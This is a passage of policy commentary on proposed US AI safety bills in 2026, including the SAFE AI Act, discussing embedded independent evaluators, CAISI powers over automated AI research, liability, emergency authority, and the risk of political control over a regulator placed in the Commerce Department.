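In September, Schiff (2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*) called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions, but his own bill relies on outside organisations. Evaluators who share an office with a company's engineers for years may start to see problems as the engineers do. The American nuclear regulator stations inspectors at power plants and limits how long each can stay at one site. AI evaluators could rotate in the same way.

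The bill would also require models to meet government safety standards and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. CAISI could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep people meaningfully involved in research, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. A narrower proposal, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have CAISI only track such automation, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides.

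The bill also includes civil penalties and emergency authority over models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Jacobs describes the bill as "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states.

The more power the monitor has, the more it matters who controls it. All three bills put the regulator in the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can fire at will. A law would make it harder to end the monitor's duties by renaming it, but a secretary who opposed regulation could still decline to block anything. Another could hold up a company that had annoyed the White House, and developers will take that possibility seriously after the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. Published standards, written reasons for decisions and quick appeals would limit both kinds of abuse.

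Developers will also try to influence the monitor's powers before it has them. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's leaked draft bill could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now.

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with formal support from both parties, though Maloy is the only Republican formally supporting it. Its sponsors released the text as a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. If the bill became law, the Commerce Secretary would get the emergency powers almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start.
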